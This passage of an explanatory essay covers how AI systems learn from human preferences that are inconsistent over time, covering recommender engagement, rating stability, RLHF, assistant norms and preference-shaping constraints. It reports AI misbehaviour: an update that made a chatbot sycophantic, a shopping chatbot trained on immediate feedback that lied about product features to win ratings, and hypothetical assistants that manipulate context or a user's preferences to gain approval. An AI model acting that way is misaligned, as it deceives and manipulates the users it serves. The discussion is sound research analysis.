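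Longer sessions can also reflect more valuable visits. If the company had instead raised q from 0.8 to 0.875 with no moreishness, sessions would also have grown from five items to eight, but a visit would have been worth +8 instead of +2. The company can't distinguish these two cases by session length alone.

Moreishness is not always bad, because content that is hard to put down may also be better. If an item's value is 2 + p instead of 2, where p is its moreishness, the value of a visit rises to about 6.5 when p is about 0.55, then falls to zero by the time p is about 0.9. Engagement can be misleading even without system 1. A user who has to watch a long series of instructional videos, when one short video would have done, spends more time and gets less out of each minute.

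The model can also be used to guide design. Suppose the company replaces one item in ten, at random, with a reminder to take a break, which has no value, no pull and no effect on how much more the user wants to see. The user whose ten-item visits were worth nothing now gets +1.4 from a visit. But the user who faced no moreish content drops from +5 to +4.4, because the reminders only waste her time. The company therefore needs to know which kind of user it has before adding reminders.

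Kleinberg and colleagues suggest finding out with a survey that asks users how long they wanted to stay, which the company can compare with how long they did stay. Someone who wanted five items and looked at eight overshot by three, which implies a moreishness of 0.75. Surveys produce far less data than clicks, but a company can use a small one to check whether session length is a trustworthy guide, and keep using session length where it is. Eliminating overshoot would be a poor goal in itself, because someone who never visits doesn't overshoot.

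Both the survey and the model favour system 2's preferences. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly treat these as the person's actual preferences. This is the long-run criterion again, and it needs the same defence, because someone who says at breakfast that she meant to watch five videos may have forgotten how much she enjoyed the sixth.

### What it takes to steer an algorithm

Users could also try to correct the company's mistake themselves. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out when this is worth the effort. In his model, a user's system 2 decides only whether to start on an item, and her system 1 determines how long she stays with it. The algorithm recommends whatever it predicts will keep her longest, and updates its estimate of what kind of user she is after each response.

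In one of his examples, someone opens a music service while she works. She wants calm music, but she is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her and keep her listening for longer. If she plays the singer's songs whenever the service suggests them, the algorithm will keep suggesting them. She can refuse, which shows what she wants, but then she misses some music she would have enjoyed.

Suppose calm music is worth 10 to her each time and the singer 8. If enough listeners are like her, the algorithm will offer calm music from the start, given that such listeners tend to refuse the singer. If they are too rare, it starts with the singer, and she has to give up 8 now to gain an extra 2 on every later occasion. With a discount factor of γ per occasion, refusing is worthwhile if

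2γ/(1 − γ) > 8,

which means that γ must be above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as a horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which here has to be longer than five occasions. A listener with a shorter horizon plays the singer every time, and the algorithm never learns that she wanted anything else. If the singer were worth 9 instead of 8, she would need a horizon of ten. So steering takes the most foresight when the user has the least to gain from it, which makes the result somewhat less alarming than it first looks.

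A "not interested" button can help, even if pressing it is a nuisance. Suppose pressing it is as bad for her as losing 1, and she listens to the singer for twice as long as to calm music. She can press the button and still play the singer a little under half the time. Her loss from signalling falls from 8 to about 1 + 4 = 5, and the horizon she needs falls from 5 to 3.5. The button is informative because listeners who actually want the singer have no reason to press it.

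Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and discount exponentially, and that the algorithm knows how each type of user behaves. Present bias would make steering harder, because refusing is unpleasant now and the benefit comes later. A listener could sincerely plan to refuse the singer tomorrow and then press play.

### Ratings that change from one session to the next

A rating seems more deliberate than a click, since the person has stopped to judge something. Developers rely on these judgements when they fit a Bradley-Terry model to people's comparisons of a chatbot's responses. They usually collect each comparison once, so they don't find out whether the person would give the same answer again.

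Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeatedly asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient had eight features, including the number of children who depended on them, the years of life they stood to gain and any past violent crimes. Participants made 60 comparisons in each of up to five sessions, over as long as two weeks. Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session, in shuffled form so that people wouldn't recognise them. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

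On average, these people changed their answer to a repeated comparison 6 to 20 per cent of the time. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. Keswani and colleagues compared the 153 people who were least stable, both in their answers and in the decision rules that best fitted them, with the 147 who were most stable. A neural network version of the Bradley-Terry model, fitted to each person separately, was wrong 16 percentage points more often for the unstable group than for the stable group. A language model trained on everyone's answers together was wrong 5 points more often. For the unstable group, a model fitted to one session also tended to become less accurate over the following sessions.

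Keswani and colleagues argue that the changes weren't just random noise, partly because people changed their answers more on comparisons they found difficult. This is weak evidence, because Bradley-Terry noise would also cause the most changes when two options are nearly equal. A better test would compare changes within a session, where each repeated comparison came up twice, with changes between sessions. If someone changes her answer as often within a session as between sessions a week apart, noise is enough to explain the changes. If she changes it more often between sessions, something about her or her circumstances has probably shifted. The study has some evidence of such shifts, since decision rules fitted to different sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

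Even when a shift is real, its cause may be unclear. The people with stable answers came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, in which case a developer should prefer their early answers, or they may have been working out what mattered to them, which would make the later answers better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which from choices alone, even choices collected over weeks, and that developers need to ask people for their reasons.

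### When approval doesn't last

People may have no fixed view on kidney allocation. It is more worrying if people approve of a response and later wish they hadn't received it, because a developer who trains on that approval will produce more responses like it.

OpenAI had a similar problem with an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which it released on 25 April 2025. The update made the chatbot markedly more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. In a passage that Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes, OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had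 been limiting sycophancy. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes an earlier post in which the company admitted it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers felt the model was slightly "off" before release, but users in A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups, responded well to it, and OpenAI released it. The Decoder reports that the chatbot's new memory feature made the problem worse, so the ratings were not the only cause. The users who pressed thumbs-up may also not have been the ones who complained, in which case the episode shows users disagreeing with each other rather than with themselves.

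Researchers have to ask the same person twice to find out whether their approval lasts. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this in *RLHS* with a shopping chatbot. The shopper has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but can't see the products' features and has to ask the chatbot about them. They trained two versions of the chatbot on feedback from another language model playing the shopper. For one version, the simulated shopper gave feedback straight after the conversation. For the other, it first found out whether its purchase met the requirement, a method they call hindsight simulation.

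Immediate feedback depends on how the shopper expects the purchase to turn out, and the chatbot can improve that expectation by lying, which it did. In one case, none of the three televisions had 8K resolution, but the chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that two did, while the one trained on hindsight feedback told the truth.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the two chatbots. Each person rated the service from 1 to 5, learned whether anything they had bought met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then return the item. The "true utility" in the table is −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable item.

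| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once the outcome was known | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returning the item) | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating would have no reason to prefer either chatbot, though the other three rows show that one was much worse for its users. The training also had a small effect outside shopping. On a separate test of sycophancy, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the one trained on immediate feedback 0.700, and the one trained on hindsight 0.667.

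This is strong evidence that immediate approval can be misleading, but it doesn't show that the shoppers were inconsistent. They wanted 8K resolution throughout. Like Norma with her yellow box, they were wrong about what they were getting, so their later rating is clearly the one to trust.

When someone knew the facts on both occasions, it is harder to say which judgment to trust, because hindsight is biased too. For example, a woman might regret going to a party when she thinks about it at seven the next morning. A developer who always trained on hindsight would build a chatbot that talks her out of going.

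### Ratings in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, looked for the same problem outside the laboratory, in conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. The researchers say a conversation has "disempowerment potential" if it could leave people with false beliefs, replace their value judgements with the chatbot's, or take value-laden decisions out of their hands. In 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential of any one kind, but about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential.

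They then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users appeared to have actually adopted a false belief. But the share was well below average when users had apparently acted against their own values or made a value judgement that wasn't really theirs. Some of these users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then come back to write things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

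The low ratings are less informative than they look because the researchers recognised these cases largely by the regret that users expressed, and users who express regret can be expected to give poor ratings. The high ratings are also limited evidence, because each covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a chatbot that asked them what they thought instead. A language model did the classifying, and it was within one level of human raters more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale has only four levels.

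Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which developers use in training to predict which responses people will prefer. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering responses, generated 32 responses to each and picked the one that the model scored highest. Picking responses this way made disempowering ones neither much more nor much less common, whereas the raw thumbs-up ratings would have favoured them. This preference model was also designed to favour honesty and harmlessness, but that wasn't enough to discourage disempowerment much.

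### Regret that people express and regret that researchers infer

Only some of the researchers recorded anyone regretting anything, although all of these findings seem to be about regret.

| Evidence | What counts as regret | Did the person express it? |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues' shoppers | Returning a purchase that they had chosen minutes earlier | Yes, though the purchase was hypothetical |
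| Sharma and colleagues' users who sent drafted messages | Writing in the same conversation that they wished they hadn't | Yes, as far as a language model could tell |
| Sharma and colleagues' conversations with disempowerment potential | Nothing; the researchers judged what might go wrong | No |
| OpenAI's withdrawn update | Public complaints about the chatbot | Yes, but perhaps not by those who had approved |
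| Kleinberg and colleagues' platform users | Staying on after system 2 has had enough | No, the model assumes it |

Researchers who count only expressed regret will miss a lot of the regret people feel. Someone who sends a message and loses a friend over it may never reopen the conversation. Most of the users who had come to believe in conspiracies showed no regret, and some had ended relationships because of those beliefs.

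Researchers who infer regret run the opposite risk of substituting their own view of what people should want. A man who asks Claude what to write to his sister, sends it word for word and gives it a thumbs-up may have handed over a decision he should have made himself. Or he may be bad at writing letters and glad of the help. Sharma and colleagues allow that the high ratings could reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others. A follow-up question a month later would help distinguish these possibilities in a way that the thumbs-up and the transcript can't.

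### A student who wants solutions now and hints later

Shirali mentions that a long conversation with a chatbot may suit a student who is learning, while an engineer who needs a quick answer wants a short one. The same person can have either need at different times. In an invented example, a student uses a chatbot for her physics problems. It offers her a full solution and a hint for each problem, and she picks the full solution 24 times out of 30. A week later, on the day of a quiz, the chatbot's company shows her 10 of the same pairs and asks which option would have been better. She picks the full solution twice.

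If the company pools the data, it finds that she chose full solutions 26 times out of 40, a log-odds of +0.62, and its chatbot gives her full solutions from then on. If it had shown her all 30 pairs again and she had answered at the same rate as in the follow-ups, the result would have been a tie. To notice the problem, the company only needs to also record when she made each choice. Ten follow-ups are enough in her case because a gap between 80 and 20 per cent would rarely arise by chance.

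An analyst who suspects present bias would model how the student makes each choice. A full solution saves her effort now, but she will have learned less by the day of the quiz. While she works, she counts that learning at only β times its value. Suppose the analyst knows from other evidence that her β is 0.8. If she chooses the full solution 80 per cent of the time, the effort saved exceeds 0.8 times the learning lost by about 1.4 on the log-odds scale. To use her later choices too, the analyst has to decide what she weighs when she looks back. She might count last week's effort in full, or ignore it because it is over.

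| When she looks back, she | Effort saved by a full solution | Learning lost | Better for her with β set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the effort in full | 12.6 | 14.0 | Hints, by 1.4 |
| Ignores the effort | 2.5 | 1.4 | Full solutions, by 1.1 |

Both rows fit all 40 choices equally well, but they lead to opposite advice. Even though the analyst knew the right bias and its exact strength, he can't say which response is better for her in the long run. Her later, calmer answer shows her long-run preference only in the first row.

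The company could distinguish between the two by asking her on Sunday, when both the effort and the quiz are still to come, which she would like for Wednesday's problems. She should ask for full solutions about 25 per cent of the time if the first row is right, and about 71 per cent if the second is right. Asking in advance is therefore more useful here than asking afterwards, although asking afterwards is easier because a developer can add a rating button to old conversations.

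An analyst who separates the choices she made at work from those she made on quiz day gets two orderings, one with full solutions on top and one with hints. Bernheim and Rangel's unambiguous choice relation ranks neither option above the other. To discard either set of choices, the analyst needs evidence that she misunderstood what she was choosing. He could ask her, just after she reads a full solution, how well she expects to do on a similar problem in the quiz. If she expects to get eight in ten right and gets four, she was wrong about what the solution was teaching her, and he has grounds to discard her choices of full solutions. If her forecasts are accurate, he has no such grounds and should keep them.

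He should also check that the options were the same. Suppose most of the 24 full solutions came in the last hour before homework was due. She may want hints when she has time and solutions when she doesn't, which is a consistent preference. She had no deadline on quiz day, so she answered for when she has time. The company could discover this only if it had recorded the deadline.

The log is least useful to someone who wants to rebuild her preferences around the core ones, because it covers only one subject, which makes it hard to judge how central each preference is. He would have to ask her why she wants each kind of help. Suppose she says that she likes hints because she wants to pass the course, become an engineer and explain things to her study group, and that she likes full solutions because she wants to go to bed. Hints are then connected to three of her other goals and full solutions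 to one, so he keeps the preference for hints. Another student with the same 40 choices might work night shifts to support a child and need full solutions to stay in the course. He should also ask for reasons on both occasions, because a student who has just done badly in a quiz will think of quiz-day reasons.

### What to record with a rating

All of these methods fail on the student's log for the same practical reason, which is that a thumbs-up or a choice between two responses normally reaches the developer without its circumstances. Most of them are easy to record at the time and impossible to reconstruct afterwards:

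- when the person gave the rating, and whether this was before, during or after the thing she was rating;
- what state she was in, such as hurried, tired or upset, and whether she had a deadline;
- whether she knew yet how things had turned out;
- whether she was judging one response or saying how she would like the chatbot to behave in future;
- whether she volunteered the rating or the company picked her at random.

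The last item matters because people who come back to complain aren't typical of everyone who might have complained. To compare earlier and later judgements fairly, the company should choose a random sample of ratings and ask the same people to rate the same responses again. It doesn't need many repeat ratings if it uses them, as Kleinberg and colleagues suggest, to check where the easily collected data are reliable.

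A person's state is the most sensitive of these to record. A company could guess from the time of day and her typing that she is tired or distressed, but she may not want it to, and it might use the guess to sell her something. It is usually better to ask. The student could answer "Are you in a hurry?" with one tap, and the company would have learned more about her 24 full solutions from that answer than from another thousand ratings without it.

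## Acting on preferences that remain inconsistent

A company that records the time of each rating will learn that its student wants full solutions while she works and hints on quiz day, but it still has to decide what to give her. Most methods start by trying to combine these conflicting preferences into a single ranking. Some economists and AI researchers think this is the wrong aim, because people can manage perfectly well with inconsistent preferences.

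### Valuing options instead of preferences

Robert Sugden's alternative is to value what people can choose, regardless of what they do choose. *The Opportunity Criterion* (Sugden, 2004) proposes a form of consumer sovereignty that doesn't assume coherent preferences. One set of options gives a person more opportunity than another if it contains everything in the other set and something else that she might conceivably want. By this standard, a canteen that serves cake and fruit is better for the cake-eater than one that serves only fruit, and nobody has to find out which she really prefers.

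In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden compares this to choosing a pension at 30. A larger pension is better than a smaller one, even if you have no idea whether you will want to spend it on a cruise, social care or finding homes for stray dogs.

Sugden doesn't expect anything underlying people's choices to be more consistent than the choices themselves. Thoma looks for consistency in people's more basic desires, but Sugden replies that someone's sense of what matters to her may change with the situation as much as her taste in snacks does.

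Sugden also objects when Bernheim discards an investor's valuation because the investor fails a test on compound interest. He compares the two descriptions of the asset, by growth rate and by final payout, to two languages, neither more correct than the other. He also doubts that someone untrained in finance separates the facts about the payout from his own impatience. This objection is weaker here than for cake and fruit, because an investor who means to spend the money needs to know how many dollars he will get, and he can't calculate that from the growth rate.

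### Someone who pays to lose an option

The smoker who pays a friend to lock up her cigarettes is a harder case. Like the people in Gul and Pesendorfer's model, she would give something up to have fewer options. But in Sugden's formal analysis, being able to restrict one's own later opportunities has no value.

In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, Sugden answers this objection, which Christian Schubert raised. Sugden accepts that some people want outside constraints, for example against addictive products, and that wanting them isn't always irresponsible. But he thinks these people are exceptions, and that inconsistent choices are much more common among people who don't want to be constrained.

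Sugden is also more interested in whether public policy should help the smoker lock up her cigarettes than in whether she may do so. In a competitive market, one business will sell her a locked box and another will sell her a way to open it. Keeping the box shut may therefore require a ban on selling her a way to open it, which would stop her from buying what she wants on Tuesday because of what she wanted on Monday. He concedes that his criterion may need amending for such cases, but doesn't say how.

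Schubert would ask instead whether institutions let people try out and learn new preferences. Sugden replies that most people doing their weekly shopping would rather have a well-stocked supermarket than a niche shop full of things they have never eaten. He also suspects that smokers who want to quit are thinking about lung disease rather than their opportunities to learn.

Fumagalli (2022), in *Preferences versus opportunities*, disputes Sugden's view that self-constraint is exceptional. The two may be thinking of different behaviour. Experiments find that people will pay little for commitment, but many restrict themselves in ways that are free, such as not keeping biscuits in the house. Fumagalli also asks why policy should favour the self who acts over the self who plans, when the planner's choices are often better for the person.

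His other objections apply even to people who never restrict themselves. Sugden's criterion compares two sets of options only if one contains the other, so it can't say whether a canteen that replaces cake with soup offers more opportunity or less. Many policies add some options and remove others in this way. Counting the options doesn't solve the problem. Ten kinds of chocolate cake outnumber a choice between cake and fruit, but it is hard to explain why they are the poorer choice without mentioning what people want. (Sugden has since extended his criterion to compare some economic regimes.)

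Extra options can also leave people worse off. Suppose the law requires two shops to close on Sundays. If the law is repealed, each may open to stop the other from taking its customers, and both end up working an extra day for the same sales.

Fumagalli favors relying on people's informed preferences, which he thinks economists can often reconstruct. He denies that this commits economists to objectionable paternalism, because they can also respect people's autonomy. For example, they might accept a short cooling-off period before a purchase but reject subliminal advertising.

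His criticisms are stronger than his alternative. The alternative helps the cake-eater no more than it helped Joe, because both people already know what cake and fruit are like.

### Whether rational people need a utility function

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a single utility function is neither an accurate description of people nor something that rationality requires.

A standard reward function scores each moment using only the current state and action. Whether eating cake breaks a promise depends on what the person said yesterday, so the function doesn't account for the promise unless the designer includes it in today's state. A utility function over whole histories avoids this problem, but it still assumes that the person can compare any two histories.

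Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who could stay in a democratic country, where she risks poverty, or move to one with material security but no political freedom. She might prefer neither option without considering them equally good. If she did consider them equally good, an extra $1,000 for staying would make her prefer to stay, but it may not if she can't compare them.

The usual argument that she must be able to compare them is a money pump:

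1. She starts with the option of staying, and agrees to swap it for moving.
2. She then agrees to swap moving for staying with $1,000 less.
3. Neither swap went against her preferences, but she now has something she likes less than what she started with.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite the philosophers Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen, who reply that a person can avoid the loss by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. For example, once she has given up the option of staying with all her money, she refuses to stay with less.

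This defence works well for people who can't compare their options, but less well for people whose preferences reverse. Suppose the cake-eater pays 50 cents on Monday to swap tomorrow's cake for fruit, and on Tuesday would pay another 50 cents to swap back. She would end up with cake and a dollar less, which is worse than the cake she turned down on Monday. Following the rule saves her the second 50 cents, but she has to keep the fruit when she prefers the cake. The woman choosing a country can follow the rule without ever acting against her current preference.

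### Norms for an assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system with norms that suit its role and that the people it affects would negotiate. They think developers already do something like this. A person who rates a chatbot's answers for helpfulness is usually judging them by a standard for good answers, not reporting what she wants for herself.

A general-purpose assistant would be held to the standard of a good assistant, which remains uncertain about the user's preferences and doesn't assume that what she wants in one situation is what she wants in another. If her options are hard to compare, it helps her make an informed choice without pretending to know which is best. It recognises that her values can take priority over her immediate requests, lets those values change but does not manipulate her, and may refuse to harm other people.

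They would still allow a system to learn a single reward for narrow tasks in which people willingly trade one value against another, such as buying groceries or doing maths homework. But a person's preferences can conflict even within a narrow task, as the cake-eater's do over food and the student's do over homework.

An assistant that follows norms must still act when the smoker's preferences conflict. If it locks up her cigarettes on Monday and she asks for the code on Tuesday, it faces the same choice her friend did. Withholding the code may respect her values but not her autonomy. A more specific norm could settle this, for example by keeping every lock shut for 24 hours. But for that day, the norm puts her Monday preference above her Tuesday one, and whoever writes it needs a reason for that.

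One advantage of a published norm over an ordering that a system infers is that the user can know about it beforehand. If a tutor that gives only hints and a service that gives full solutions are both available, the student can choose which to sign up for. Her choice may still depend on when she makes it, since she might choose differently the night before a deadline.

### Acting only where her preferences agree

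An assistant can also work with a partial ordering, which ranks one option above another only if all of the person's preferences agree, and ask the person when they disagree. For example, if someone's snack rankings depend on when she makes them, an assistant ordering her snacks would choose one over another without asking only if she ranks it higher every time.

| Rank | A day ahead | On the spot |
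|---|---|---|
| First | Fruit | Cake |
| Second | Yoghurt | Crisps |
| Third | Cake | Fruit |
| Fourth | Crisps | Yoghurt |

She always prefers fruit to yoghurt and cake to crisps, so the assistant can rule out yoghurt and crisps without asking her. It then asks her to choose between fruit and cake.

This sensibly reduces four options to two, but it doesn't resolve the reversal. If she chooses like the original cake-eater, she will pick fruit 8 times in 10 when the assistant asks a day ahead, and cake 7 times in 10 when it asks on the spot. The assistant avoids ranking fruit against cake, but whoever decides when it asks still largely determines which one she picks.

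The assistant could ask her once when she is planning and again when she is hungry, and act only if the answers match. If the two answers were independent, they would match 38% of the time, and the assistant would need a default for the other 62%. A better solution is to let her decide when the assistant should ask about snacks. If she says "on Sundays" both times, she has a consistent preference about the procedure, even though her choice of snack changes. If her answer to this question also changes, the assistant still has no consistent preference to act on.

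Learning a separate reward for each setting creates another problem. Suppose an assistant earns 10 points for pleasing her when she chooses on the spot and 6 when she chooses a day ahead. If it aims to maximise total points, it has an incentive to delay every question until she is hungry. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe this as an incentive to manipulate the context.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' remedy builds on Thornley's work on systems that have no preference about whether people shut them down. The assistant would rank outcomes only if they involved the same settings at the same times. It could compare cake with fruit when the question comes at noon, but it would have no preference between asking at noon and asking the day before. They say it remains unclear how to build this into systems at scale.

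### Mixing options when preferences form a cycle

Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, is designed to work even if preferences form a cycle. The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a single number, which makes a cycle impossible. Nash learning instead uses a model that takes two responses and predicts how often people prefer the first. It then looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. The policy can assign probabilities to several responses instead of always choosing the same one. Such a policy is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each offer a response and the person picks the winner.

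Suppose the shopper with cyclic preferences among three boxes of ornaments picks box 1 over box 2 in 80 per cent of comparisons, box 2 over box 3 in 70 per cent, and box 3 over box 1 in 60 per cent. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison ranks box 1 first and the other two equal. A system that maximised the fitted reward would always give her box 1, even though she picks box 3 over box 1 60 per cent of the time.

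The Nash equilibrium gives her box 1 with probability 1/3, box 2 with probability 1/6 and box 3 with probability 1/2. Each probability is proportional to how decisively she chooses between the other two boxes. Against box 1, the mixture wins

1/3 × 0.5 + 1/6 × 0.2 + 1/2 × 0.6 = 0.5

of the comparisons, counting a box against itself as half a win. It also wins exactly half against box 2 and half against box 3.

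That is a fair way to treat a cycle over many choices, but it is less attractive for a single purchase. She gets box 2 one time in six, although she would usually rather have box 1. The mixture also doesn't explain her preferences. If they form a cycle because she notices a different colour in each comparison, pointing this out to her might be more useful.

The method helps even less with the cake-eater. A cycle needs at least three options, so her reversal between cake and fruit isn't a cycle. When her choices are pooled, the equilibrium is to always give her the snack she picked more often. The answer therefore depends on when the data were gathered, as it did with the Bradley-Terry model.

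If the developer tells the model when she made each choice, the method gives her cake when she chooses on the spot and fruit when she chooses a day ahead. This describes the conflict accurately but doesn't resolve it. In practice, Nash learning also keeps the trained policy close to the starting policy. This can produce a mixture of cake and fruit, but the proportions then depend on the starting policy as well as her preferences.

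### Whether a system can manufacture approval

A system that talks to someone every day may also change what she wants. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, therefore treat a person's preferences as part of the situation that a system affects. In their proposal, the system tries to improve her well-being within five constraints:

- Conflict between her immediate wants, goals, identity and values must stay below a limit.
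- At the end of the period, she must endorse how things went, or at least not regret it too much.
- Her preferences must stay reasonably close to what they would have been under a baseline policy, such as minimal intervention.
- The system must not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- The less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it must keep her options open.

They write the second constraint, reflective endorsement, as

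D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε.

Here τ is everything that happened, θ_T is her preferences at the end, D is how dissatisfied those preferences make her with what happened, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the designer will allow.

This constraint favours the preferences a person has at the end of the period. The student may wish the chatbot had given her hints if the period ends on quiz day, but be glad of the full solutions if it ends at midnight, just after she has handed in her homework. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the result depends on when the period ends, and suggest that a designer could require endorsement over a longer time.

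The system may also have shaped the preferences a person uses to judge it. Suppose an assistant often tells the akratic smoker, truthfully, that she seems more relaxed after a cigarette, and never mentions her plan to quit. Six months later, she no longer wants to quit. She endorses the past six months, and her wants no longer conflict with her values. An assistant that had helped her keep trying might do worse on both constraints, because she would still be torn and might resent the effort. The first assistant hasn't told her anything false, so it may satisfy the constraint on beliefs as well.

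The limit on influence is the most direct safeguard against this, but it gives the least protection to people who are almost evenly torn, because a small shift in their preferences is enough to win their approval. Suppose that, under the baseline policy, she would have rated the six months at −1, where any rating above 0 counts as approval. If the limit allows the assistant to shift her preferences enough to raise this rating by 1.5, the assistant can bring it to +0.5. The same shift would not win the approval of a smoker who would have rated the six months at −4.

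A tighter limit would protect people better, but it could stop an assistant from helping a smoker lose her desire for cigarettes. Kanwal and Tran recognise that comparing people with how they would be without any intervention does not suit cases such as addiction. They describe their mathematics as a sketch, and leave open how to measure endorsement and choose the baseline.

Requiring every version of a person to approve would make it harder to manufacture her approval. Kanwal and Tran discuss a similar criterion from Carroll and colleagues, which requires a policy to be at least as good as doing nothing under every reward function the person might have. They object that doing nothing always passes this test, so it would often be the recommendation. Under either rule, one dissenting preference is enough to block a change.

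To look for manufactured approval, a developer could randomly assign smokers who want to quit to use the assistant or go without it. Both groups would then judge the same record of six months' use. If the users approve and the others are appalled, the assistant has probably changed the standard its users judge it by. That isn't always bad, since music lessons also teach people to value things they used to ignore. But people who sign up for music lessons have asked for that change, while the smokers only asked for help quitting.
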